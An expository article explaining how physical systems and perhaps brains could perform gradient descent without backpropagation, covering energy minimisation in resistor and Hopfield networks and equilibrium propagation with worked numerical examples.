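# Gradient descent without backpropagation in brains and physical systems

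## Gradient descent, backpropagation and the claim in dispute

Gradient descent is a method for improving any system that has adjustable parts and a measurable error. It finds how the error would change if each part moved slightly, then moves every part a little in the direction that lowers the error. Almost all artificial neural networks learn by some version of this method, and they nearly always use the backpropagation algorithm to work out the directions. Brains also learn by adjusting a vast number of parts, chiefly synapses, the connections through which nerve cells influence one another. Researchers have argued since the 1980s over whether brains do this in anything like the same way.

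A ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl, and a stretched web of springs settles into its resting shape, without any calculation of a slope. Some researchers now argue that electrical circuits, and perhaps brains, can learn in much the same way, with the physics supplying the gradient that backpropagation would otherwise calculate.

### Loss, parameters and gradient

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the signals it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the products, usually applies a fixed activation function to the sum, and sends on the result. The weights are the network's parameters, which change slowly through learning. The neurons' activity is its state, which changes with every new input. Other systems also have states and parameters. In a circuit, the voltages are the state and the conductances of the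 components are the parameters. In a network of springs, the positions are the state and the stiffnesses are the parameters. In a brain, the parameters are the synaptic strengths.

A loss is a number that measures how far a system's outputs are from the desired ones. A common choice is half the square of the difference, which is zero when the output is exactly right. Since the output depends on the parameters, so does the loss, and the gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. If raising a weight by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.04, the entry for that weight is about 40. Gradient descent then applies one rule to every parameter:

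new value = old value − step size × gradient entry

The step has to be small because the rates are accurate only near the current setting. In practice, engineers usually estimate the gradient for each step from one example or a small batch rather than from all their data, which makes the procedure *stochastic* gradient descent.

In a network with many layers, it is hard to tell how much each parameter contributed to an error. This is the credit assignment problem. Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, give the example of a child learning to name letters, whose wrong pronunciation may come from faulty synapses in speech areas, visual areas, the regions between them, or all of these. Wang and Halassa (2022) point out in *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems* that a sensory neuron may be several connections away from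 the movement that earned a reward, so the right change at its synapses depends on what happened far downstream.

### A quantity, a movement and a calculation

Reed and Marks (1999) noted in *Neural Smithing* that "backpropagation" refers both to an efficient way of calculating derivatives and to a whole training procedure that uses them. In the broader sense, "the brain does not use backpropagation" sounds like "the brain does not follow the gradient", which is a much stronger claim. From here on, "backpropagation" means only the method of calculating derivatives.

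The gradient exists whether or not anyone calculates it, just as a hill has a slope whether or not anyone measures it. Gradient descent uses the gradient to decide how to change the weights, and backpropagation is one way of calculating the gradient. Either can be used without the other. An engineer can calculate a gradient by backpropagation and give it to a different optimizer. An engineer can also estimate the gradient without backpropagation, though more slowly, by raising each weight slightly in turn, running the network again and noting the change in the loss. A system can even lower its loss without calculating a gradient. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) surveys a large family of methods that only evaluate the loss at different settings and use the results to choose the next settings.

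Backpropagation is used because it takes much less computation than testing weights one at a time, which requires a fresh run of the network for each weight. According to *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible* (2019), the work in a feedforward network, where signals run only from input to output, grows with the square of the number of weights under classic numerical methods, but in proportion to that number under backpropagation. For a million weights, the difference is a factor of roughly a million. A physical or biological alternative therefore has to find the gradient without a separate trial for every synapse.

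### Backpropagation on two weights

The smallest network that shows the whole algorithm is a chain in which an input *x* connects to a hidden neuron through a weight *w₁*, and the hidden neuron connects to the output neuron through a weight *w₂*. We leave out the activation function for now and set *x* = 2, *w₁* = 1.5 and *w₂* = 4, with a desired output of 7.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
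| Hidden activity | *w₁* × *x* = 1.5 × 2 | 3 |
| Output | *w₂* × hidden activity = 4 × 3 | 12 |
| Loss | ½ × (12 − 7)² | 12.5 |
| Error at the output | 12 − 7 | 5 |
| Gradient entry for *w₂* | output error × hidden activity = 5 × 3 | 15 |
| Error at the hidden neuron | output error × *w₂* = 5 × 4 | 20 |
| Gradient entry for *w₁* | hidden error × input = 20 × 2 | 40 |

The top three rows are the forward pass, and the remaining four are the backward pass. A neuron's "error" here is the rate at which the loss rises as that neuron's activity rises. The hidden neuron's error is 20 because each extra unit of hidden activity adds 4 units of output, and each extra unit of output adds 5 to the loss. Multiplying rates along a path like this is the chain rule of calculus. Raising *w₁* by 0.001, to 1.501, changes the output to 12.008 and the loss to 12.540. The loss rises by 0.040, a rate of 40, which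 confirms the gradient for *w₁* from the backward pass.

One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 lowers *w₁* to 1.1 and *w₂* to 3.85. The output drops from 12 to 8.47, and the loss falls from 12.5 to about 1.08. With a step size of 0.1, the output would instead swing to −12.5 and the loss would rise to about 190.

Larger networks repeat the same arithmetic. In the notation of Scurria (2026), in *Backpropagation as Physical Relaxation*, the errors δ of layer ℓ come from those of the layer above:

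δ_ℓ = (W_{ℓ+1}ᵀ δ_{ℓ+1}) ⊙ σ′(z_ℓ)

W_{ℓ+1} is the grid of weights from layer ℓ to the layer above. The raised T, for transpose, means that the same grid is used in the opposite direction. The last factor is the slope of each neuron's activation function at its current input, and ⊙ means neuron-by-neuron multiplication. Each gradient entry is then the activity of the sending neuron times the error of the receiving neuron, as in the table. Backpropagation saves work by reusing each neuron's error. If the hidden neuron had a thousand inputs instead of one, the same error of 20 would be used for all thousand weights. This is why, according to *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026), computing all the gradients takes about as much work as one forward pass.

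### What looks hard for a brain

*Weight transport.* The algorithm gets the hidden error of 20 by multiplying the output error of 5 by 4, the value of *w₂*. A computer reads *w₂* from memory. In a brain, *w₂* is the strength of a synapse from the hidden neuron onto the output neuron, and *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) stresses that chemical synapses carry signals in only one direction. The error would have to return by another route, which would also need a strength of 4, and then 3.85 after the learning step. Whittington and Bogacz report that two-way connections between cortical neurons are far more common than chance would produce, but they are not always present, and even where they exist something would have to keep the two strengths aligned. Learning may not require this match, however. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for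 deep learning* (2016), Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random weights, and their networks still learned.

*A separate backward phase.* The error of 5 can't be computed until the forward pass has finished, and the error of 20 can't be computed until the 5 has been passed back. Weights near the input must therefore wait for every layer above them, which *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* lists as the update-locking problem. The backward signal must also not change the forward one. In the table, the hidden neuron's activity stays at 3 when an error of 20 arrives. Wang and Halassa observe that real neurons may express both their inputs and their errors through changes in the same spiking output, so it is hard to see how a circuit would keep the two apart.

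*Stored activity.* The gradient entry for *w₂* is 5 × 3, where 3 is the hidden neuron's activity in the forward pass. The University of Edinburgh's course notes, *Backpropagation of Derivatives*, state that every derivative combines a local slope, derivatives already computed, and values from the forward computation. If a new input drives the hidden neuron to 9 before the error returns, the product becomes 45 and the synapse changes three times as much as it should. A brain receives sights and sounds continuously, so it would need to store each neuron's earlier activity until the matching error came back.

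Experiments and theory both suggest that synapses change by a local rule, one that uses only quantities at the synapse's own location, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins. At the synapse *w₁* those activities are 2 and 3, but the 20 is not available there. Whittington and Bogacz describe the lack of any local signal carrying it as historically a major criticism. They add that real neurons communicate in discrete spikes, so it is unclear how a cell would obtain the slope σ′ that the formula requires.

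In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), Francis Crick called most such networks "unrealistic in important respects". Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* (2021) quotes him as saying in 1989 that "it is unlikely that the brain actually uses back propagation". One of his reasons, according to *Backprop Diffusion is Biologically Plausible*, was that errors would have to travel rapidly backwards along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output away from it.

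These objections are strong against the algorithm copied line by line from a computer, but it is less settled how far they apply beyond that. Whittington and Bogacz concluded that newer models, in which errors arise inside the network and synapses obey simple rules, overturn thirty years of dogma about what the brain could implement. Six years later, García Fernández and colleagues still called a biological implementation highly implausible. Scurria proved that ordinary backpropagation is itself the step-by-step version of a physical relaxation, exact after 2L steps in a network of L layers. That removes the separate phases, but the equations still contain the transposed weights, so a matching backward path is still needed.

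### The argument from physics

The alternative to finding a biological version of the backward pass is to ask whether the gradient could arise another way. Scellier, Mishra and colleagues (2022) state the strong version of this idea in *Agnostic Physics-Driven Deep Learning*, writing that in natural physical and biological systems, genuine gradient-based learning "may result from generic, relatively simple mechanisms, without backpropagation". Their argument, written as premises, is roughly as follows.

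1. Physical systems settle into a minimum of an energy without computing the energy's gradient.
2. Learning is the minimisation of a loss over parameters.
3. Under suitable conditions, a system's physical response carries the gradient of the loss to each parameter.
4. Brains meet those conditions, or equivalent ones.
5. So brains need not implement backpropagation in order to learn by gradient descent.

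Premise 1 concerns the system's state and its energy, while premise 2 concerns its parameters and the loss. The energy is whatever quantity the system's own dynamics lower as it settles, and Scellier and colleagues note that it need not be physical energy. The loss measures error against a target that may have no effect on the system. A circuit can therefore settle perfectly every time without improving at any task, so the first two premises do not by themselves imply learning.

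Premise 3 has to supply the connection, and a theorem supports it. Scellier (2020), in *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics*, keeps stochastic gradient descent and changes only how the gradient is calculated. The method, equilibrium propagation, compares how a system settles with and without a slight push on its output, so each parameter needs only information available at its own location. The phrase "under suitable conditions" is important, however, because those conditions exclude many systems.

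Premise 2 is very permissive, since even blind trial and error satisfies it. A brain could minimise a loss while following the gradient only loosely, only on average, or not at all, in which case the argument would explain a kind of learning that brains do not do.

The argument is most likely to fail at premise 4. In *Equilibrium Propagation Beyond Energy Based Models*, Kendall argues that gradient-following dynamics are so common in physics that early nervous systems could plausibly have evolved to exploit them. He grants that biological neurons lack the property the original method depends on, which is that a network can serve as its own backward path. But he argues that a standard mathematical model of the neuron comes close enough for an extended method to work. Only recordings from brains can show whether that model is the right one.

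Even if every premise is granted, the conclusion is only that brains need not use backpropagation, so they may still run something close to it. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) argue that brains probably do. Researchers have found neurons in humans, monkeys, mice and birds, and across many areas of the cortex, that respond to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli. Max and colleagues reason that if the cortex represents errors explicitly and its synapses can change, it should use those errors as fully as it can, and that backpropagation is the most effective known way to do so. Their circuit model approximates backpropagation without separate phases. Whether a brain wired like that would be implementing backpropagation or only arriving at the same gradient depends on the meaning of "implement", which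 the two camps sometimes use differently.

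## How physical systems settle into energy minima, and why that is not yet learning

The argument from physics starts with the many systems that reach a minimum although nothing in them calculates a slope. They do so only under conditions that the picture of a ball in a bowl leaves out, and the quantity they lower is rarely the one a learner has to lower.

### Forces that follow a slope

Imagine a bead on a spring inside thick syrup. Call its position *x* and the spring's energy E(*x*). The spring pulls the bead with a force of −dE/d*x*, which points downhill and is stronger where the slope is steeper. The syrup resists with a drag proportional to the bead's speed. A light bead in thick syrup gathers almost no momentum, so pull and drag balance at every moment and the speed follows the force. In units that set the drag coefficient to 1:

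d*x*/d*t* = −dE/d*x*

This is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The force is the negative gradient, so no component has to measure or store it. E can only fall, because its rate of change is the slope times the velocity, or −(dE/d*x*)², which is negative until the slope reaches zero. With E = ½*x*² and a start at *x* = 1, the bead is at 0.37 after one unit of time and at 0.007 after five. Because the steps are infinitely small, the bead can't overshoot the minimum as the two-weight network did with a step of 0.1.

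A physical system can settle into an energy minimum without taking the steepest path down. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* calls a system energy-based if its motion never increases some quantity E. This includes systems that descend at an angle to the steepest direction because some of their parts respond faster than others.

Without the syrup, inertia carries the bead past the minimum. A bead of mass 1 released at *x* = 1 reaches the bottom at a speed of 1, climbs to *x* = −1, and swings back. The sum of its energy of motion and the spring's energy stays constant, so it swings forever, passing through the minimum twice in every cycle without stopping. Planets orbit the Sun for billions of years for the same reason. Friction makes a system settle by carrying the surplus energy away as heat, so premise 1 of the argument is false for systems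 without friction. With a little friction, the bead overshoots several times and then comes to rest where it would have in the syrup.

At small scales, molecules constantly jostle everything. This adds random kicks to the force in the equation, with a strength set by the temperature T, so the system never comes to rest. It visits every position, spending time at each in proportion to exp(−E/T), which is the Boltzmann distribution. If T is 0.01, the bead on its spring typically wanders about 0.1 to either side of the bottom. Of two states whose energies differ by 2T, the system occupies the lower one about seven times as often. The system still minimises its free energy, which is the average energy minus the temperature times the entropy, a measure of how widely the states spread. Scellier and colleagues allow for this case by letting the E in their scheme be a free energy. Boltzmann machines,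 a family of neural networks, deliberately use noise to learn the probabilities of patterns in a set of data and then generate new patterns by sampling.

A system's energy can have several minima. Suppose the energy is ¼(*x*² − 1)² + 0.1*x*, which has two valleys with a hump between them. A damped bead that starts at 0.5 rolls right and stops near 0.95, where the energy is about 0.10. The other valley, near −1.05, is deeper, at about −0.10, but the bead would have to climb over the hump to get there. A settling system therefore reaches a minimum near its starting point, which need not be the lowest. Noise can help, because a run of kicks in the same direction sometimes carries the bead over the hump.

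### Resistor networks

Electrical circuits are the simplest case in which settling does useful work. Connect two resistors in a row between a 1-volt input and ground, and take the voltage *v* at the junction between them as the output. Engineers call this circuit a voltage divider. Let *g₁* be the conductance (the inverse of resistance) between input and output, and *g₂* the conductance between output and ground. The energy function is

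E = ½[*g₁*(1 − *v*)² + *g₂v*²]

Each term of E is half the power that one resistor turns into heat. The slope of E with respect to *v* is *g₂v* − *g₁*(1 − *v*), which is the current leaving the junction minus the current arriving. At the minimum the two currents are equal, so *v* = *g₁*/(*g₁* + *g₂*). When both conductances are 1, the output is 0.5 and E is 0.25. At an output of 0.4 or 0.6, E would be 0.26.

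The voltage follows the same equation as the bead. Any real junction stores a little charge, so when more current arrives than leaves, charge builds up and the voltage rises at a rate equal to −dE/d*v* divided by the junction's capacitance. With a capacitance of 1 and a start at zero, the output is 0.43 after one unit of time and 0.49 after two. Winn and Katifori (2026), in *A Beginner's Guide to Physical Networks*, derive the same behaviour for resistor networks of any size. For fixed input voltages, the resting voltages are those that minimise the power the network dissipates. Physicists call this the Thomson or Dirichlet principle, and *How to Train Your Resistive Network* (2026) uses it to derive the response of the circuits it trains.

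A settled circuit is in a steady state but, unlike a bead at rest, it keeps dissipating power. The divider dissipates 0.5 units for as long as the input stays on. Circuits with nonlinear components, such as diodes, minimise a different quantity, the co-content. For each component, this is the area under the curve of current against voltage. For an ordinary resistor, that area is ½ × conductance × voltage², the same as its term in E above. *Beyond backpropagation* (2022) gives co-content as an example of a physical network minimising something other than its physical energy.

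*Coercivity and Local Convergence of Physical Learning in Linear Circuits* (McGinnis, Li and Mori, 2026) uses a larger circuit, with six nodes and seven resistors. One node is held at 1 volt, one is grounded, and one is the output. Every free voltage depends on every conductance. To find these voltages, a computer would have to invert a matrix describing the whole network, and no part of the inverse can be computed separately from the rest. The circuit settles to these voltages even though the current through each resistor responds only to the voltages at its two ends.

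### Hopfield networks

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield applied the idea of an energy to memory. In the simplest version of a Hopfield network, each neuron is on (+1) or off (−1), and each pair of neurons shares a weight that acts equally in both directions. The network's energy is minus the sum, over all pairs, of the weight times the two neurons' states. The neurons update one at a time, each taking the sign of its total weighted input, and no update can raise the energy.

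A network of three neurons can store the pattern (+1, −1, +1). Hebb's rule sets each weight to the product of the two neurons' states in the pattern, which gives +1 between neurons 1 and 3 and −1 for the other two pairs. The pattern then has an energy of −3. If the network starts from a damaged copy, (+1, +1, +1), the energy is +1 and neuron 2 receives an input of −2, so it switches to −1 and restores the pattern. The reversed pattern (−1, +1, −1) also has an energy of −3, although it was not stored. Larger networks can have other unwanted minima, called spurious attractors, and a network that starts near one will settle into the wrong memory.

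The guarantee that the energy never rises depends on the weights being symmetric. Cortical neurons break this condition because each one either excites its targets or inhibits them, so when an excitatory and an inhibitory neuron connect to each other, the two weights have opposite signs. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models* notes that such a network may not have an energy function, although some still come to rest.

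### Two landscapes

In all these examples the state changed while the spring's stiffness, the conductances or Hopfield's weights stayed fixed. Premise 2 of the argument concerns those fixed quantities. In *Learning without neurons in physical systems*, Stern and Murugan (2022) divide a physical learner into its state, its parameters and a rule by which the state's response to a stimulus changes the parameters. They stress that the physical dynamics do not compute the loss. Settling produces the response, but the rule for changing the parameters has to come from something else.

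*The Physical Effects of Learning* (Stern, Liu and Balasubramanian, 2024) describes two landscapes. In the physical landscape, each location is a setting of the system's state and the height is the energy. In the learning landscape, each location is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss. The system in the paper settles much faster than it learns, so its state stays at a minimum of the physical landscape while its parameters move slowly across the learning landscape.

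In the voltage divider, the physical landscape is a parabola over *v* with its lowest point at *g₁*/(*g₁* + *g₂*). Suppose the target output is 0.8. The learning landscape is then a surface over the plane of *g₁* and *g₂*, and its height is the loss, ½(*v* − 0.8)². Its lowest points form a straight valley along the line *g₁* = 4*g₂*, where the loss is zero. Changing a conductance reshapes the parabola and moves the resting voltage, which determines the loss. A divider with equal conductances settles at the bottom of its parabola, at *v* = 0.5, but still has a loss of 0.045.

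The coupling leaves a physical trace once a network has learned. *Physical networks become what they learn* (Stern, Guzman and colleagues, 2024) showed mathematically and in simulated resistor networks that the steepest directions of the learning landscape near a solution correspond to the shallowest directions of the physical one. In one simulation, training produced a crack of low-conductance resistors between high-voltage and low-voltage regions. Changing the resistors in the crack harmed performance on the task most. An observer who didn't know the task could locate these resistors by measuring how the voltages respond to random disturbances. The trace comes from changes to the parameters during learning.

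### What happens when the parameters settle too

Many physical parameters can drift, so the conductances might also move downhill in energy as the voltage settles. In the divider, the slope of the settled energy with respect to *g₁* is ½(1 − *v*)², and with respect to *g₂* it is ½*v*². At an output of 0.5, both slopes are 0.125, so moving downhill would reduce both conductances.

| Quantity lowered | Slope for *g₁* | Slope for *g₂* | Result of sliding downhill |
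|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, ½[*g₁*(1 − *v*)² + *g₂v*²] | 0.125 | 0.125 | Both shrink equally; output stays at 0.5 |
| Loss, ½(*v* − 0.8)² | −0.075 | 0.075 | *g₁* grows, *g₂* shrinks; output rises |

Both conductances shrink at the same rate, so their ratio never changes and the output remains 0.5 until the circuit stops conducting. The energy does not depend on the target of 0.8, so a target of 0.1 would produce the same motion.

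The outcome is worse for a divider that already produces the right output. With *g₁* = 4 and *g₂* = 1 the output is 0.8, but the slopes are 0.02 and 0.32, so the weaker conductance shrinks much faster. After one unit of time the output has drifted to about 0.86, and it continues toward 1. Even the equal divider stays at 0.5 only if its conductances are exactly equal, since any small difference between them grows.

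Larger networks have the same problem. Stern, Dillavou and colleagues (2023), in *Physical learning of power-efficient solutions*, point out that the slope of the settled power with respect to any conductance depends on the square of the voltage drop across it, and so is never negative. Following this slope downhill can therefore only shrink conductances. The researchers also note that scaling all the conductances down by the same factor cuts the power by that factor but leaves the outputs unchanged, so the network can save power without learning anything.

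Their experiments measured how far the two goals conflict. To a circuit of adjustable transistors that already had a rule for reducing its error, they added a term that moved the conductances down the power gradient. Over 150 tasks, strengthening this term led to solutions that used less power and had larger errors. In simulations with a weak term, the power saving grew in proportion to the term's strength, and the error grew in proportion to its square. A small amount of power minimisation therefore saves power while adding little error, which is useful to an engineer, but it works only alongside a rule that reduces the error.

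*Parametric Majorization for Data-Driven Energy Minimization Methods* (Geiping and Moeller, 2019) describes a similar failure in computer vision, where engineers train an energy function so that its minimum is a good image. Its toy case has a state *x*, an input *y* and the energy (θ*x* − *y*)². The state settles at *y*/θ, and the task is to learn the scale θ. One shortcut avoids calculating how the settled state depends on θ by setting *x* to the desired answer and adjusting θ until the energy has no slope in *x* there. Setting θ to zero meets this condition, but the energy then no longer depends on *x*, so every state is a minimum. Researchers call this a collapse of the energy function. A divider collapses in the same way when both its conductances shrink to zero, because E is then zero at every output voltage.

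### Imposing the answer

Letting a system's parameters move downhill in energy works better if someone holds its state where it ought to be. Pashine, Hexner and colleagues (2019), in *Directed aging, memory and Nature's greed*, cut sheets of foam into irregular networks of struts and left them squeezed inside a rigid box. Most materials bulge at the sides when compressed. Poisson's ratio measures how much, and for the fresh networks it was 0.38. After long enough in a box at least 15% shorter than the network, the ratio became negative, meaning that a network squeezed from two sides drew in its other two. When networks aged under shear, compressed in one direction and stretched in the other, the ratio came to depend on the direction of squeezing. It fell from about 0.4 to 0.2 along the direction compressed during aging, and rose to between 0.8 and 0.9 along the other.

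The struts weakened without a computer selecting which ones. In the group's model, each spring softens at a rate proportional to its stiffness times the square of its compression, so the springs that store the most energy soften fastest. The group also cut unaged foam into the shape of an aged network. This copy reproduced only part of the change, so aging had altered the foam's stiffness as well as its geometry.

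Stern and Murugan class such cases as unsupervised physical learning, and by their broad definition the foam did learn. The Hebb rule in a Hopfield network works similarly. The derivative of the network's energy with respect to a weight is minus the product of the states of the two neurons it connects. If the neurons are held in a pattern while the weights follow gradient descent on the energy, each weight therefore changes exactly as Hebb's rule requires. In both cases, the right state is imposed from outside, and the parameters adapt to lower that state's energy.

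This process does not stop when the circuit reaches the target. If the divider's output is held at 0.8 while the conductances slide, the slopes are now 0.02 for *g₁* and 0.32 for *g₂*. So *g₂* shrinks sixteen times as fast, which moves the free output toward 0.8. After about 2.4 units of time, *g₁* is 0.95 and *g₂* is 0.24, and the divider would give 0.8 on its own. But the slopes haven't changed, because they depend on the imposed voltage and not on the free output. By 3.1 units *g₂* has vanished and the free output is 1. Pashine and colleagues' rule also multiplies each change by the stiffness at that moment, which slows the end of the process without halting it. All the stiffnesses in their model eventually tend to zero, and they treat the model as valid only for early times. Experimenters can choose the box and the aging time so that the material ends up useful, but then they are judging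 the error, which a learning system would have to do itself.

### Why adding the loss to the energy fails

A gentler method is to push the output towards the target instead of fixing it there. Adding β times the loss to the energy, where β is the strength of the push, does this. In the divider it amounts to connecting the output to a 0.8-volt source through a third resistor of conductance β. The whole system, target included, then has one energy to lower, and the output settles at

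*v* = (*g₁* + 0.8β)/(*g₁* + *g₂* + β)

With both conductances at 1, the output is 0.6 for β = 1, 0.75 for β = 10, and 0.794 for β = 100. The loss falls almost to zero, but only because the source is pushing the output. Neither conductance has changed, so the output returns to 0.5 when the source is disconnected.

Letting the conductances relax at the same time doesn't fix the problem. For β = 1 the slopes are 0.08 and 0.18, so *g₂* shrinks faster than *g₁*, and the divider's own output improves for a while. It then passes 0.8, as it did with the output held in place, and reaches 1 when *g₂* reaches zero. Later *g₁* falls to zero too. The output is then exactly 0.8, and both the energy and the loss are at their minimum of zero. But only the source is holding the output there, and without it the output would be connected to nothing.

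Scellier and colleagues note that one step of gradient descent approximately minimises the loss plus a penalty for moving the parameters away from their old values. But a physical system cannot take this step just by tying each parameter to its old value with a stiff spring, adding the loss to the energy, and settling to the combined minimum. The divider shows two reasons. First, adding the loss moves the state, so the system lowers the loss of the pushed output, which is 0.02 at *v* = 0.6, instead of the 0.045 loss of the output it gives by itself. Second, the input alone pushes both conductances down, with the slopes of 0.125, before any target is present. Scellier and colleagues therefore first adjust a control on each parameter until the input no longer moves it, and only then apply a weak push, so that any remaining movement comes from the error.

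## How a small push makes a settling system reveal the gradient

Subtraction can also remove the input's own effect on the conductances. Scellier and Bengio (2017), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, measure the slope of the energy with respect to each parameter without the push and again with it, then keep only the difference.

### Settle, push, settle again, compare

Let E be the energy function, and let C be the loss as a function of the system's state, defined even for states the system would never reach on its own. For one training example, equilibrium propagation works as follows.

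1. Apply the input and let the state settle to a minimum of E. This is the free state, and its output is the system's answer. For each parameter θ, record the slope ∂E/∂θ, the rate at which the energy would rise with that parameter if the state stayed put.
2. Add β times the loss to the energy, where β is a small number, and let the state settle again, this time to a minimum of E + βC. This is the nudged state. Record the same slopes.
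3. Subtract each parameter's first slope from its second and divide by β. Move the parameter a small step against the result.

Scellier and Bengio proved that as β approaches zero, the result in step 3 converges to the exact gradient of the loss at the free state. So the method lowers the loss of the output the system settles to without the push.

For the divider with equal conductances and a target of 0.8, the true gradient was −0.075 for *g₁* and +0.075 for *g₂*. The procedure approaches these values as the push weakens:

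| Quantity | Free state | Nudged, β = 0.1 | Nudged, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output *v* | 0.5 | 0.5143 | 0.5015 |
| Slope for *g₁*, ½(1 − *v*)² | 0.125000 | 0.117959 | 0.124255 |
| Slope for *g₂*, ½*v*² | 0.125000 | 0.132245 | 0.125747 |
| Estimated gradient for *g₁* | | −0.0704 | −0.0745 |
| Estimated gradient for *g₂* | | +0.0724 | +0.0747 |

A step against this gradient raises *g₁* and lowers *g₂*, whereas descending the energy lowered both. Learning also stops when the output is correct. A divider with *g₁* = 4 and *g₂* = 1 already gives 0.8, so a push towards 0.8 leaves its state unchanged and neither conductance changes. The slopes of 0.02 and 0.32 that moved this divider away from its correct answer are the same in both states, so they cancel in the subtraction.

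### Why the difference is the gradient

Scellier and Bengio (2017), in *Equivalence of Equilibrium Propagation and Recurrent Backpropagation*, give a short proof. It uses the energy of the whole system, push included, after it has settled:

F(θ, β) = minimum over *s* of [E(θ, *s*) + βC(*s*)]

Suppose β rises slightly. F changes directly at the rate C(*s*), because the loss now counts for more. The state *s* may also shift, but at a minimum the energy is flat in every direction the state can move, so a small shift changes F by a far smaller amount, which vanishes in the limit. The slope of F with respect to β is therefore the loss at the settled state. By the same reasoning, the slope of F with respect to θ is the explicit slope ∂E/∂θ at the settled state, which steps 1 and 2 record.

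For any smooth function of two variables, differentiating first by one and then by the other gives the same answer in either order. Applied to F, this means that

d/dθ [C at the settled state] = d/dβ [∂E/∂θ at the settled state]

When β is zero, the left side is the gradient of the loss. The right side is the rate at which the push changes the slope at the parameter, which step 3 estimates.

Four settled energies of the divider, with *g₂* fixed at 1, show the equality in numbers.

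| | β = 0 | β = 0.01 | Rise along the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g₁* = 1 | 0.2500000 | 0.2504478 | 0.0004478 |
| *g₁* = 1.01 | 0.2512438 | 0.2516842 | 0.0004404 |
| Rise down the column | 0.0012438 | 0.0012364 | −0.0000074 |

Dividing the rises along the rows by 0.01 gives 0.0448 and 0.0440, which are close to the loss before and after the increase in *g₁*. Dividing the rises down the columns by 0.01 gives 0.1244 and 0.1236, which are close to the slope at the first resistor without and with the push. The bottom right corner is −0.0000074 whether one subtracts the rows or the columns. Dividing it by 0.01 twice gives −0.074, near the true −0.075. Measuring how the push changes conditions at a resistor therefore also measures how the resistor affects the loss.

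In *Towards a Biologically Plausible Backprop*, an earlier version of the work, Scellier and Bengio (2016) remark that the parameter θ and the push β play symmetric roles. They do so because a single energy depends on both, so the proof holds only for systems that have such an energy and settle to a minimum of it in both phases. The minimum must also move smoothly as β and θ change. Later variants relax some of these requirements, including the need to know the energy.

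### What each component has to measure

In a resistor network, the slope with respect to each conductance depends only on the voltage drop across that resistor, so the update needs only that drop in the two states. The target affects the network only through the push at the output.

A Hopfield network whose neurons have continuously varying firing rates works the same way. Each weight changes in proportion to the product of its two neurons' firing rates in the nudged state minus the same product in the free state, divided by β. This applies Hebb's rule to the nudged state and its reverse to the free state, which lowers the nudged state's energy and raises the free state's. Scellier and Bengio also proved that a small enough push never raises the loss, so the rule lowers the energy of the slightly better state.

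Both resistors in the divider touch the output, which makes credit assignment look easier than it is. A harder case has three resistors in series between a 1-volt input and ground, each with a conductance of 1, with the output at the junction nearest the ground. The output's free voltage is 0.333, and its target is 0.5. A push with β = 0.01 raises the output to 0.3344 and the other junction from 0.6667 to 0.6672. The resistor at the input end does not touch the output, yet the voltage drop across it shrinks from 0.3333 to 0.3328. That change alone gives an estimate of −0.0184 for the gradient with respect to its conductance, close to the true value of −0.0185.

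For circuits of ordinary resistors, *A Conservation Law for Equilibrium Propagation and Coupled Learning* (McGinnis, Kline and Mori, 2026) gives a form of the rule without a small push. Each gradient entry is the resistor's voltage drop in the free state multiplied by its drop when the experimenter sets the inputs to zero volts and feeds a current equal to the output error into the output. In the divider, both free drops are 0.5. With the input at zero, a current of 0.3 into the output raises the junction to 0.15, so the drops are −0.15 across the first resistor and 0.15 across the second. The products are −0.075 and 0.075, which is the exact gradient.

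As in backpropagation, each gradient entry is the product of a forward signal and an error. But here the resistors that carry the input to the output also carry the error current back, which avoids weight transport.

In their first tests, Scellier and Bengio simulated Hopfield-type networks with one, two and three hidden layers on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The networks classified every training image correctly and misclassified 2% to 3% of new ones.

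### How strong the push should be

At β = 0.1 the estimate for *g₁* is off by about 6%, and at β = 0.01 by about 0.6%. The error shrinks in proportion to the push, but a weaker push also shrinks the signal. At β = 0.01 the slope at the first resistor differs between the two states by only 0.6%, so a component that measures the slope with a 1% error would mostly be responding to noise.

Stern, Hexner and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Learning in Physical Networks*, tested this trade-off on a simulated network of pipes with 512 junctions, trained by a closely related method called coupled learning. They added random errors to every pipe's measurements. The errors spoiled learning mainly when the push was small, and a stronger push restored it. A stronger push did not help when the conductances themselves drifted, but faster learning did.

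Pushing in both directions eases the trade-off. In *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deep ConvNets*, Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2021) compared a state nudged towards the target with one nudged away from it with equal strength. In the divider, β = 0.1 and β = −0.1 together give −0.0753 and +0.0751, which is more accurate than a single push one-tenth as strong. The leading errors of the two pushes have opposite signs and cancel, so the remaining error shrinks with the square of β.

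A remedy that takes less computation, since it still needs only a free and a nudged state per training example, is to choose the sign of β at random for each example. The errors then tend to cancel over many examples. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, found that random signs were competitive with the two-sided method even on a large image-recognition task.

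### Earlier methods with two phases

Comparing two settled states is an older idea. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski used it in the 1980s to train Boltzmann machines, noisy networks that learn the probabilities of patterns. The network runs once with the data imposed on some of its neurons and once without. Each weight then changes according to how much more often its two neurons are active together in the first run. In 1991, Javier Movellan described contrastive Hebbian learning, a noiseless version for Hopfield networks with graded neurons. The network settles once with its outputs free and once with them held exactly at their targets.

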